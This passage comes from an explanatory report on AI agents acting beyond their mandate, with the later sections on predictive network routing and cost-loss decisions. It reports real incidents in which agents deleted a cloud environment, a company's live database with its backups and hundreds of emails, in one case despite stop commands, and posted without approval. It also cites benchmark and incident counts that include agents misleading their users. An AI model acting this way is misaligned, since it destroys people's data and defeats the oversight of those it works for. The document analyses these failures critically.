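The number of opportunities alone could explain much of the gap. Most tasks in the drift benchmark contain six marked shortcuts, and a run counts as drift if the agent takes any of them. An agent that took each shortcut with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, would drift in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of runs on these tasks. With the same habits, it would fail only 10% of runs on a test with one forbidden action per task.

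Reported rates also depend on how researchers choose their tasks. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents took one of its shortcuts in at least two of eight trial runs, which removes tasks where agents rarely or never do so. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted careless agent would trigger more of its traps than a scripted careful one. Both rules make a test better at distinguishing agents but make its average rate useless for predicting behaviour in ordinary work. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) has the most extreme design. It gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated rules, and the models kept to the rules in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Because these tasks had no permitted route, the violation rates are an upper bound for work where one exists.

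The choice of product made a huge difference in Qu and colleagues' test but almost none in Zhang and colleagues', where three products, including OpenHands, had rates between 18.1% and 19.7%. This discrepancy is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues gave every product the same tools for the task and left the forbidden action open in all of them, which may have overridden the default behaviour that set OpenHands apart in Qu's test. If so, a product's safety depends a good deal on whether its user keeps the default settings.

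The rate at which an agent oversteps in ordinary work is roughly the share of tasks that offer a tempting opportunity to overstep, multiplied by the chance that the agent takes it. These benchmarks measure that chance, using tasks that nearly all offer such an opportunity. If only one ordinary task in 50 did, an agent that took the opportunity 20% of the time would overstep in 0.4% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many ordinary tasks offer a tempting opportunity, for office work or for networks.

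Even a very low rate of out-of-scope decisions could matter on a network, because the system makes so many decisions. A controller that made 1,000 decisions a day and went out of scope once in 10,000 would do so about every ten days. Controllers that adjust link costs with conventional optimisation software may behave nothing like a language model with access to someone's files. The benchmarks are most relevant to the newer agents that operators are putting on top of such controllers.

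### What users complain about

Complaints give a view of ordinary use, though a distorted one. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With a language model's help, they found 6,623 complaints about how an agent had carried out delegated work and sorted them into 23 categories.

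Agents that acted outside the task accounted for 7.5% of the complaints, and agents that took consequential steps without asking accounted for another 4.2%. Only 1.2% concerned agents that asked for permission or input when they should have proceeded. More complaints were about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%) or ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%). Some of those ignored instructions may well have been limits on what the agent could do, so the categories may overlap.

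These percentages are shares of complaints, not tasks. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and the collection leans towards coding communities. To measure actual experience more directly, Mittal and colleagues showed short scenarios to 73 frequent users of agents and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. How often people complained about a category on Reddit did not correlate with how many of the 73 had experienced it.

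The same 73 people considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. They rated acting without asking as both serious and hard to notice, so complaints probably understate how often it happens. Users can hardly miss an agent that asks too often, so the small number of complaints about this suggests either that agents seldom do it or that people don't much mind. The survey gives some support to the second explanation, since participants rated asking too often 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, against 4.2 for getting round security controls. However, each participant rated only five categories, so each category's score comes from 14 to 17 people. Someone using one coding agent may also be more patient about questions than night-shift staff who have to answer hundreds of them.

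### Counts of real incidents

Two organisations that test advanced AI models have published counts of incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

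Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that rate is weak evidence about normal use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and a mistake in the prompt led agents in some runs to treat the task as impossible by permitted means. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world, and it could not tell how far the agents took their surroundings to be real. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not independent failures.

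The research organisation METR assembled a broader collection for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and did something to mislead.

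The 44 incidents on METR's list are only those it could find and considered worth including. METR picked the most interesting cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests, and it knows about the other incidents on the list only because companies chose to describe them. Anthropic's prominence on the list may reflect the detail of its reports more than the behaviour of its models. METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, but this offers limited reassurance because incidents that left no trace would not be on the list.

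### Four incidents

Counts like these show little about how an incident happens or whom people blame afterwards. Four well-documented cases from December 2025 to spring 2026 show this better. None occurred on a telecommunications network, but in two of them the agent could change live infrastructure.

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which cites a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. One of the newspaper's sources, identified in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* as a senior AWS employee, said that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without human intervention. The agent was Kiro, Amazon's coding tool.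 Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, according to the newspaper's account as reported in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The engineers' exact instruction is not public.

Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". In its own statement, Amazon does not describe what Kiro did, and it denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which is sensible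 whichever side is right.

The second case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in spring 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it, which led to a 30-hour outage. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that it treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The agent used a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, which it found on a developer's machine. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that this token gave access to everything in the account.

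In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames the design of Railway's service because it asked for no confirmation, did not confine the token to one environment, and kept the backups in the same place as the data. He also writes that PocketOS did not know the token could delete live data. Abdelwahab answers that the request carried valid credentials and that Railway's system treated it like any other. But he concedes that Railway had not made each token's level of access obvious, and that customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made on the website but could not undo those made by software. Railway recovered the data and, with *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), extended the 48-hour period to deletions made by software.

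In March 2026, an agent's unauthorised act at Meta had consequences much larger than the act itself. An engineer used the internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval, though only the engineer was supposed to see it. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no right to see. The Information, which first reported the incident based on internal documents, attributed the exposure to an agent acting without approval.

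Meta confirmed the incident but not that interpretation. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), company spokesperson Tracy Clayton says that the agent only answered a question, that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident with other checks, and that nobody mishandled user data. Both accounts can be true because they concern separate events. The agent's access to the forum allowed the unauthorised post, and the engineer's access to the data settings allowed the exposure. The post would have been out of scope even if the advice had been correct, and the advice could have done the same damage if a person had posted it.

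In the fourth case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, carried on despite repeated commands to stop. The task required only reading messages, but the agent also had the access needed to delete them.

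Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation, which nobody seriously disputes. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses older material when space runs out, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox, and in Goldman (2026) Yue calls trusting it with the real one a "rookie mistake". She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its settings, but she was not sure whether she had missed one.

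Yue's case is the most worrying of the four for anyone who runs an agent on a standing mandate. Her instruction was clear, and the agent had followed it for weeks. But the limit on its authority existed only as a sentence in its working text. A long-running system condenses that text repeatedly, and each time can remove the limit.

### The agent or its access

The companies have an interest in how people explain these incidents. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if people blame one engineer's permissions. PocketOS was Railway's customer and had chosen to use the agent, so Crane has a reason to blame Railway's design. These interests don't make either explanation wrong, but they are a reason to examine the arguments on their merits.

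There is a strong practical case for blaming access. Neither outage would have happened as it did if Kiro's role had lacked the right to delete the environment and the token had covered only a test system. Read-only access would have saved Yue's emails. An operator can also inspect and test its access settings, whereas even the best combination in AuthorizationBench went out of scope in about one run in ten. An operator who knows this and still lets an agent delete live data has also made a mistake.

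But access explains only why an action was possible. Senior engineers often hold credentials that could destroy a company's data, and they very rarely use them to do so because they have a sense of what their job includes. Amazon is right that any tool or person with the same role could have caused the interruption, but that doesn't show how likely each was to cause it. In the benchmarks, every agent had access to the forbidden action, yet some took it more than twice as often as others, so differences in access can't explain the gap.

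The word "agent" also covers both a model and the product that runs it, which may come from different companies. Cursor, for example, is one company's product running another company's model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates of 1.1% in one product and 27.7% in another show how much the surrounding software can matter. When people argue over whether "the AI" was at fault, they may be talking about the model, the product's default settings or the settings a user changed. Amazon's account of the Kiro incident involves the last two, as it describes a tool that normally asks first and a person whose permissions were too broad.

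In the PocketOS case, either a narrower token or a more careful agent would have prevented the deletion. Calling the broad token or the agent's carelessness *the* cause is therefore mostly a judgement about who should have acted differently. As those terms were defined earlier, the misconfigured role and the broad token expanded the agents' access but not their authority. A company can admit that its permissions were wrong and still hold that the agent went out of scope.

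Better access settings would solve only part of the problem for the system that manages network traffic between Madrid and Paris. The operator can remove its permission to change BGP preferences, which it probably doesn't need for the job. But the system's job is to change link costs, so it has to keep that permission, which also lets it send so much traffic through Lyon that customers there lose their service.

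## How a forecast sets off a change nobody requested

The system in the Madrid–Paris case had permission to change link costs, and it changed one that evening because of a forecast that the link from Bordeaux to Paris would fill up within the hour. Getting from that forecast to the new route took several decisions, which engineers used to make one at a time and the system now makes within seconds.

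Routers have long moved traffic away from broken links without human approval. Links that still work, but badly, are harder to deal with. *Towards a Predictive Internet* (Vasseur, 2021), a white paper from the equipment maker Cisco, calls these grey failures. Packets arrive late or go missing, but the link stays up, so the routers' usual checks find nothing wrong. By the time someone has measured the problem long enough to be sure, users have noticed it. Forecasting is an attempt to move the traffic before users notice.

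### From measurement to new route

The chain has seven steps.

| Step | In the Madrid–Paris case | What an engineer used to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry (regular measurements) | Collect delay and load on every link | What to watch |
| Forecast | Project the load on the Bordeaux–Paris link | Whether a rising graph meant trouble |
| Comparison with a threshold | Check the projected load against a limit | How bad was bad enough |
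| Search for alternatives | List the Lyon path, a split over two paths and another carrier | Which alternatives were acceptable |
| Forecast of each alternative | Estimate delay and load after the move | Whether the other path had room |
| Choice | Pick the Lyon path | Which change to make, or whether to wait |
| Execution | Send the new link cost to two routers | When to make the change, if at all |

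People still decide some of these things, but they do it for every future case at once, when they choose the system's settings.

*Agentic AI CPE* (Sguotti, Troia and Maier, 2026) puts a version of the whole chain into one small device that connects a branch office to the internet over two lines, such as fibre and 4G. The device sends test packets down both lines and records the delay, the variation in delay and the share of packets lost. A small pre-trained model then forecasts the delay on each line, and the device uses a near-worst value from the forecast (the 95th percentile) instead of the average. On 11.5 hours of measurements between Milan and Helsinki, the forecasts were wrong by about 2 milliseconds on average, although nobody had trained the model on that connection.

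The operator gives the device a maximum delay, variation and loss for each application. The device grades every measured and predicted value against these limits: "excellent" below 70% of the limit, "OK" up to 90%, "poor" up to 110% and "violated" above that. If every grade on the current line is OK or better, the traffic stays there. Otherwise, it moves to the other line if every grade on that line is OK or better. If neither line meets that standard, a small language model chooses between them, taking the application into account. A voice call, for example, suffers more from a switch than a video stream does. The device repeats this process every five seconds.

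Since "poor" starts at 90% of the limit, the device can move traffic that is within its limit and is forecast to stay there. If an engineer enters a maximum delay of 100 milliseconds, a predicted delay of 91 milliseconds can be enough to trigger a switch. The researchers, not the engineer, chose the 90% threshold, and they leave fine-tuning it to future work.

### Switching too often

A system that reacts to every fluctuation will keep switching traffic between two paths, which engineers call flapping. To test their device for flapping, Sguotti and colleagues replayed four minutes of traffic conditions for a Microsoft Teams call. They set the delay on the fibre line to hover around the call's limit, while the 4G line varied a lot. The device changed lines five times, compared with 81 times for a simple rule that switched whenever the current line was over the limit and the other was under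 it.

As a result, the call met its limit 48.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% under the simple rule. Sguotti and colleagues consider this a good trade because 81 interruptions would make a call unusable. That is plausible, but they did not measure call quality.

The comparison also favours the new device in two ways. First, the simple rule had no hysteresis, the common practice of setting one threshold for leaving a line and another for going back. Second, the new device decides every five seconds, so it can switch at most 48 times in four minutes, whereas the simple rule switched every 2.8 seconds on average. Some of the improvement may therefore come from deciding less often, which needs no forecast. A cap on the number of changes might achieve much of the same improvement.

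In a separate test on ten difficult cases, the language model was cautious. It agreed with a human expert in seven. It never switched when the expert would have stayed, but it switched in only two of the five cases where the expert would have switched. Ten cases are too few to say much about its accuracy.

### Predicting what the change itself will do

Moving one call hardly affects the path that receives it, but moving a large share of a network's traffic can fill that path. A forecast based on how the path performs today may then be useless.

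Microsoft ran into this problem on the network behind its cloud business, Azure. The network has thousands of links to other networks, and Microsoft can't choose the link on which outside traffic arrives. If a link is overloaded, Microsoft can use BGP to stop announcing a block of addresses there, and traffic for those addresses then arrives by another route. It did this a few hundred times a week in the second half of 2021.

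On 4 January 2022, a 400-gigabit-per-second link reached 90% load. The operator withdrew one block of addresses, which cut the load to about 18% but pushed a neighbouring link above 80%. A second withdrawal sent the traffic to two smaller links in another location, which reached 97% and 85%. The load spread out enough to be safe only after further withdrawals. Each withdrawal was a sensible response to the link it was meant to relieve, but the first two moved the congestion to other links.

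*TIPSY* (Markovitch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system Microsoft built to predict where the traffic would go. Its basic method is to work out, for each group of similar traffic, the share that arrived on each link in the past, then remove the links that will no longer be available. When the researchers later ran it on data from before the January incident, it correctly identified the three links that became overloaded. With that forecast, the operator could have withdrawn the addresses from all four links at once, or chosen a different block.

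Markovitch and colleagues measured TIPSY's accuracy on link outages, which force traffic to move in much the same way as withdrawals do. They did not use the withdrawals TIPSY had approved, because it had already predicted that those would be safe. The three links TIPSY ranked as most likely accounted for 76% of the displaced traffic, and for about 65% when the outage was not in its training data.

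Microsoft's controller started looking for a change when a link had been more than 85% full for at least four minutes, so the trigger was a measurement rather than a forecast. The controller used the forecast only to choose among possible withdrawals. If every option looked unsafe, it returned to its old behaviour and made a withdrawal without a prediction that it was safe. This may be reasonable when a link is already congested, but it means the safety check could only influence which withdrawal the controller made, not prevent one.

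### Leaving out the forecast

A system can also learn to reroute traffic without an explicit forecast. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) describes DOTE, which takes recent traffic data, such as the last hour's, and outputs how to divide the next few minutes' traffic among the available paths.

A small example from the paper, with its numbers scaled up here, shows the advantage. Cities A and B both send traffic to D, either directly or through C, and every link can carry 60 units. In each period, one city sends 100 units and the other sends 50, and each is equally likely to be the busy one. The best single forecast is the average, 75 units from each city. For that forecast, the ideal plan is to send two thirds of each city's traffic directly, which would put 50 units on each link into D. But the busy city sends 100 units, so its direct link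 receives 67 and overflows. If both cities send 60% directly, the busy city's direct link carries 60 units, the shared link from C to D carries 40 + 20 = 60, and nothing overflows.

The average was the most accurate forecast available, but it still led to a bad plan. DOTE avoids this by learning from past traffic which ways of dividing it work well across the situations that occur. Perry and colleagues tested DOTE on real traffic, including data from Microsoft's private network, and found that it performed nearly as well as a planner with perfect knowledge of future demand. It was also 10 to 100 times faster than solving the usual optimisation problem.

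This performance makes DOTE harder to supervise. DOTE never predicts the load, so an engineer who asks why the traffic moved at five past six has no prediction to look up. The system also has no threshold that somebody could raise to make it act less often.

### Advising, preparing and acting

A system can use a forecast in three ways. It can *advise*, giving the prediction to a person and changing nothing. It can *prepare*, changing the network so that traffic can later be moved quickly or safely. Or it can *act*, moving the traffic itself. The same model can serve all three purposes, so an outsider who knows only that a network uses predictive AI knows little about how much that AI is allowed to do.

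Cisco's work on predictive rerouting has mostly produced advice. By September 2021, its forecasting engine was running in 100 networks. Vasseur, Mermoud and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive versus Predictive Networks*, tested the engine on more than 108,000 paths in 11 company networks and found that it correctly predicted 15% of the periods when applications got degraded service. The figure was 44% on paths with a regular pattern of trouble and 2% on paths that rarely had any. Conventional methods still had to handle the periods it missed, after the trouble started.

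Vasseur expected short-term forecasts to drive automatic fixes and longer-term ones to produce recommendations. Cisco's product based on this idea, WAN Insights, could only make recommendations at launch. ITPro's *WAN Insights is Cisco’s first foray into predictive network intelligence* quotes a Cisco executive who thought path selection should "probably" be fully automated eventually.

WAN Insights updates its recommendations daily, using seven days of data. It suggests another path only if problems have lasted several days and the other path has been consistently better, according to *Understanding Recommendations*, a guide from ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business. Where it has capacity figures, it also checks that the new path could carry the week's peak traffic. The customer then decides whether to act, and the guide tells customers to check for themselves that the path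 can take the load.

Later versions made it easier to accept the advice. Mohanty (2024), in *Closed Loop Automation in SDWAN via ThousandEyes*, presents the result as a closed loop, but also as a policy change "at the click of a button". The procedure in ThousandEyes' *Applying WAN Insights Recommendations* takes several clicks. An administrator requests the change, applies it, optionally compares the old and new policies, and activates the new one. Because a person still decides at each step, this is not a closed loop in the usual sense. Cisco nevertheless tells customers in an FAQ that the feature can implement corrections automatically. An operator would be wise to test which description fits its own installation.

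Cisco has since moved from suggesting changes towards making them. Its *Preventing the Most Dangerous Moments in NetOps with AgenticOps* (2026) still describes the path feature as suggesting changes, although it also promises continuous tuning. Cisco's *From Signal to Action*, published later that year, describes agents that can carry out types of action the customer has approved beforehand and send other proposals to a person. Cisco says customers will in future be able to set these limits by type of action, part of the network and time window.

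Preparation is useful when a warning is real but weak. In *PreTE*, Miao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied about a year of second-by-second measurements from the optical fibres in a large network run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. Before about a quarter of fibre cuts, the signal weakened but still carried data. Once this happened, the probability of a cut rose to 40% on average, while planners usually assume less than 1%. The warning may be very short, as half of these weak periods lasted under ten seconds.

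When PreTE detects a weakened signal, it sets up new backup routes and recalculates how to share traffic. Setting up routes across a whole network can take minutes, so doing it early saves time if the fibre breaks. The network can then move traffic onto them when the cut happens or just before. In simulations, the network could carry up to twice as much traffic as with existing methods at the same availability.

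Part of that gain comes from evenings when nothing seems wrong. If a fibre shows no sign of trouble, PreTE treats a cut as less likely than older planners would and keeps less capacity in reserve. This decision also relies on a forecast, and it carries some risk because three quarters of cuts come without warning. PreTE therefore runs links fuller on ordinary days, even if the operator thinks it bought a system only for preparing backup routes.

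### The data-centre cooling case

Google's data centres provide an early example of a system that went from advising to acting. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built an AI system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that staff found carrying out the recommendations too much work and wanted to know if they could get the same savings without it. The approval step was removed at their request.

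The 2018 system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose whichever combination within its safety limits had the lowest predicted energy use. A forecast that another setting would save energy was enough to trigger a change, even when there was no fault and none was expected.

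Operators controlled the system mainly by restricting what it could choose. The system discarded any setting in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against the operators' list of limits. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Staff could switch the AI off at any time, and ordinary automatic rules would take over. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system to a narrow range of operating conditions, giving up some savings for safety. By Google's own figures, cooling efficiency was 12% better than before at launch and around 30% better nine months later.

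DeepMind later tried a similar approach with the building-equipment maker Trane. Live trials at two other facilities cut energy use by roughly 9% and 13%. In telecommunications, NBN Co's agent for weather interference also acts on its own predictions.

### When a forecast justifies a change

Forecasts are rarely certain, so a system needs a rule for how likely a problem has to be before it acts. The cost-loss rule, best known from weather forecasting, compares the cost of acting with the loss to be expected from waiting. If a problem has probability *p*, would cause a loss *L*, and can be prevented at a cost *C*, the system should act when

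*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose an overflow on the Bordeaux–Paris link would cost the operator $50,000 in refunds and lost business, and moving the traffic would cost $5,000. The threshold probability for moving the traffic is $5,000/$50,000 = 0.1. If the forecast gives a 0.3 probability of an overflow, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000. That is more than the $5,000 cost of moving the traffic, so the system moves it.

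Over 100 such evenings, moving the traffic every time would cost $500,000, compared with about $1.5 million for waiting every time. But on about 70 of those evenings, the link would have handled the traffic without the change. A system that follows the rule correctly will therefore make many changes that turn out to be unnecessary, so staff can't judge the system by any single change.

This version of the rule assumes that the change prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction *e*, the condition becomes *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*. With *e* = 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $4,500, and the system should wait. Moving traffic off one link, for example, prevents much less of the loss if it overloads the next, as in Microsoft's cascade. The rule also assumes that the forecasts are reliable, so that losses forecast with probability 0.3 occur about three times in ten.

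Cisco tuned its engine differently. Vasseur and colleagues wanted almost every predicted problem to be real, even if the engine missed most problems, because operators would not trust automation that raised false alarms. In the example, the cost-loss rule supports acting only when *p* is above 0.9 if an unnecessary change costs $45,000, nearly as much as the problem itself. A reroute seldom costs that much directly. Losing the operators' trust might, but that loss is hard to price.

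Preparing is usually justified at a much lower probability than acting. If setting up a backup route costs $200 and would reduce the loss from $50,000 to $10,000, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss, *p*, is above 200/40,000 = 0.005. An operator could reasonably let a system prepare on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before it moves any traffic.

### Whoever sets the numbers

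The result of the cost-loss rule depends on the inputs people give it, even though the rule looks neutral. Each row below uses the Madrid–Paris figures with the changes shown.

| Situation | Probability of overflow | Threshold *C*/*L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.30 | 0.10 | Move the traffic |
| *C* also includes $12,000 of harm to customers on the Lyon path | 0.30 | 0.34 | Wait |
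| *L* is only $15,000 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Wait |
| A quieter evening, forecast one hour ahead | 0.02 | 0.10 | Wait |
| The same quieter evening, forecast six hours ahead | 0.11 | 0.10 | Move the traffic |

In the second row, the only question is whose losses count. If the operator leaves the Lyon customers out of *C*, the system will harm them by moving traffic whenever this helps Madrid and Paris, even if its calculations are correct.

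The last two rows differ only in the forecast horizon (how far ahead the system looks). If the link has a 2% chance of overflowing in each hour, independently of the others, the chance of at least one overflow in six hours is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Looking further ahead gives the system more possible problems to prevent and so more reason to act, assuming the move has no greater downsides when it has to last longer.

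Buying capacity from another carrier could easily pass the cost-loss test and still be out of scope, because passing the test does not give the system authority to act. But where the operator has allowed a type of action and set no other limit on it, *L*, *C* and the horizon determine when the system will take it, so whoever sets those values in effect sets the scope.

That person may not be the one who wrote the mandate. In the systems described above, Microsoft's engineers chose 85% load for four minutes, and researchers in Milan chose 90% of an application's limit. ThousandEyes' *WAN Insights Technical Overview* describes quality thresholds that vary by type of application. A manager who approves "keep delay low" may never see settings like these, and a supplier's software update could change them while the mandate stays the same. If the system estimates *L* and *C* from its own data,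 it can widen its own scope by raising its estimate of the harm congestion does.

The cooling system's operators partly guarded against this by setting limits on the settings separately from the energy forecast, so a larger predicted saving could not make a forbidden setting acceptable. On the Madrid–Paris route, the equivalent would be a maximum load for the Lyon path that applies regardless of the predicted loss from waiting.

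## Why a system's own forecasts can mislead it

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and on the Madrid–Paris route the system that makes the change also estimates that probability. If the estimate is wrong, the system can follow the rule correctly and still move customers' traffic for no good reason. Forecasts can mislead in several ways, and a more accurate model would fix only some of them.

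### Probabilities that are too high

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it forecasts with a probability of 0.3 happen about 30% of the time. Suppose the system forecasts a 0.3 probability of overflow on many evenings, but the link would overflow on only 6% of them. An overflow costs the operator $50,000, so the system calculates that waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000, and it spends $5,000 on moving the traffic. The actual expected cost of waiting is 0.06 × $50,000 = $3,000. Over 100 such evenings, the system wastes $200,000 while calculating that it has saved $1 million.

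Errors of this size occur in current AI models, at least on unfamiliar tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving, and for its probability of solving each one. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the model's average probability was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%.

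The model's estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. It solved three of the eight it had rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it had rated below 60%. A network forecaster gets far more practice than a model attempting open conjectures, so there is no reason to expect its error to be as large. But ranking risks well while assigning them inaccurate probabilities would still be a problem on a network, because the cost-loss rule depends on the probabilities. A system could correctly identify the riskiest evenings of the month and still act on far too many of them.

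To check calibration, engineers group past forecasts by probability and compare each group's probability with how often the event happened. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2025) plots this comparison in a graph called a reliability diagram to assess a model that allocates wireless capacity. If events forecast at 0.3 happen 6% of the time, engineers can have the system treat those forecasts as 0.06, and it will then wait under the cost-loss rule.

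Such a correction may stop working when conditions change. For *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues trained a small model to predict when AI agents would fail at a task. A standard correction reduced the model's calibration error by 44% for one agent and 58% for another, but by only 3% for a third. On simulated household chores, a new kind of task, the correction made the model intervene too rarely, and the uncorrected version usually did better. An operator that uses summer traffic data to correct its forecasts should check them again in winter.

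### Alarms about rare events

When an event is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the system checks the Bordeaux–Paris link every five minutes, and in 10,000 checks, or about five weeks, the load is heading for a real breach of its limit once. The detector catches 95% of real breaches and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other intervals. On average, it will raise 0.95 real alarms and 0.001 × 9,999 ≈ 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

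0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%.

The probability that an alarm is real can be far lower than the 95% detection rate, though the two are easily confused. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about software that detects computer break-ins. In its example, two break-ins a day leave traces in 20 of a million log records. Even if the software catches every trace, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 makes a third of its alarms false. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms. A closed loop has no staff to do this, so it could make ten unnecessary changes for every useful one.

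If the detector on the Bordeaux–Paris link caught every breach instead of 95%, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise that share to 16%, but reducing false alarms usually means missing more problems, a trade-off that Cisco accepted when it tuned its forecasting engine.

### Accurate warnings, harmful responses

False alarms matter because unnecessary changes can do harm, which Vasudev and colleagues measured for AI agents. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, their predictor rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Whenever it predicted failure, the surrounding software either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. Even so, on questions that required several facts, this lowered one agent's success rate by at least 25 percentage points. No version of the scheme improved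 another agent's performance.

Interventions rescue some runs that would have failed, but they disrupt others that would have succeeded. If *r* is the share of failing runs they rescue and *d* is the share of successful runs they spoil, intervening helps overall only when the failure rate *p* satisfies

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

For one agent doing household chores, a trial on 50 tasks gave *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68 ≈ 82%. The agent failed 89% of these tasks without help, and intervening did improve its results slightly.

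An operator could run a similar trial before letting forecasts trigger changes. Suppose moving the Madrid–Paris traffic prevents congestion on 60% of the evenings that would have had it, and causes congestion on 10% of the evenings that would not. Moving the traffic then reduces congestion overall only if the probability of congestion without the move is above 0.1/0.7 ≈ 14%. If only 9% of alarms are real, a system that acts on every alarm will cause more congestion than it prevents.

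### The best-looking route

Choosing among several options introduces error even if each forecast is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, explain why decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Every estimate contains some random error, and the option with the highest estimate is often one whose error happened to be favourable.

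Suppose ten routes from Madrid to Paris all have a true delay of 25 milliseconds. The system's forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. If the system picks the route with the lowest forecast, that forecast will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations too low. It will be about 17.3 milliseconds, which is 7.7 milliseconds below the true delay.

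| Equally good routes compared | Average apparent advantage of the best-looking route | Chance that at least one appears 5 ms faster than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 16% |
| 3 | 4.2 ms | 40% |
| 10 | 7.7 ms | 82% |
| 100 | 12.5 ms | Almost 100% |

The last column shows how a sensible-looking safeguard can fail. An operator might tell the system to leave the current route only if the forecast gain is at least 5 milliseconds. If the current delay is known exactly, this rule will allow a pointless move 16% of the time with one alternative and 82% of the time with ten. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) also finds that the bias grows with the number of options. A wider mandate usually gives a system more options, and so more chances to act on forecast gains that aren't real.

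Real routes differ in value, which reduces the expected disappointment. With three options of equal value, it is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error in their original paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

A system can overestimate an option's gain and still choose the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about picking the best treatment in an experiment, distinguishes the overestimate from regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available. If ten routes are equally good, regret is zero whichever one the system picks. But moving traffic has real drawbacks, which the system weighs against a gain that doesn't exist.

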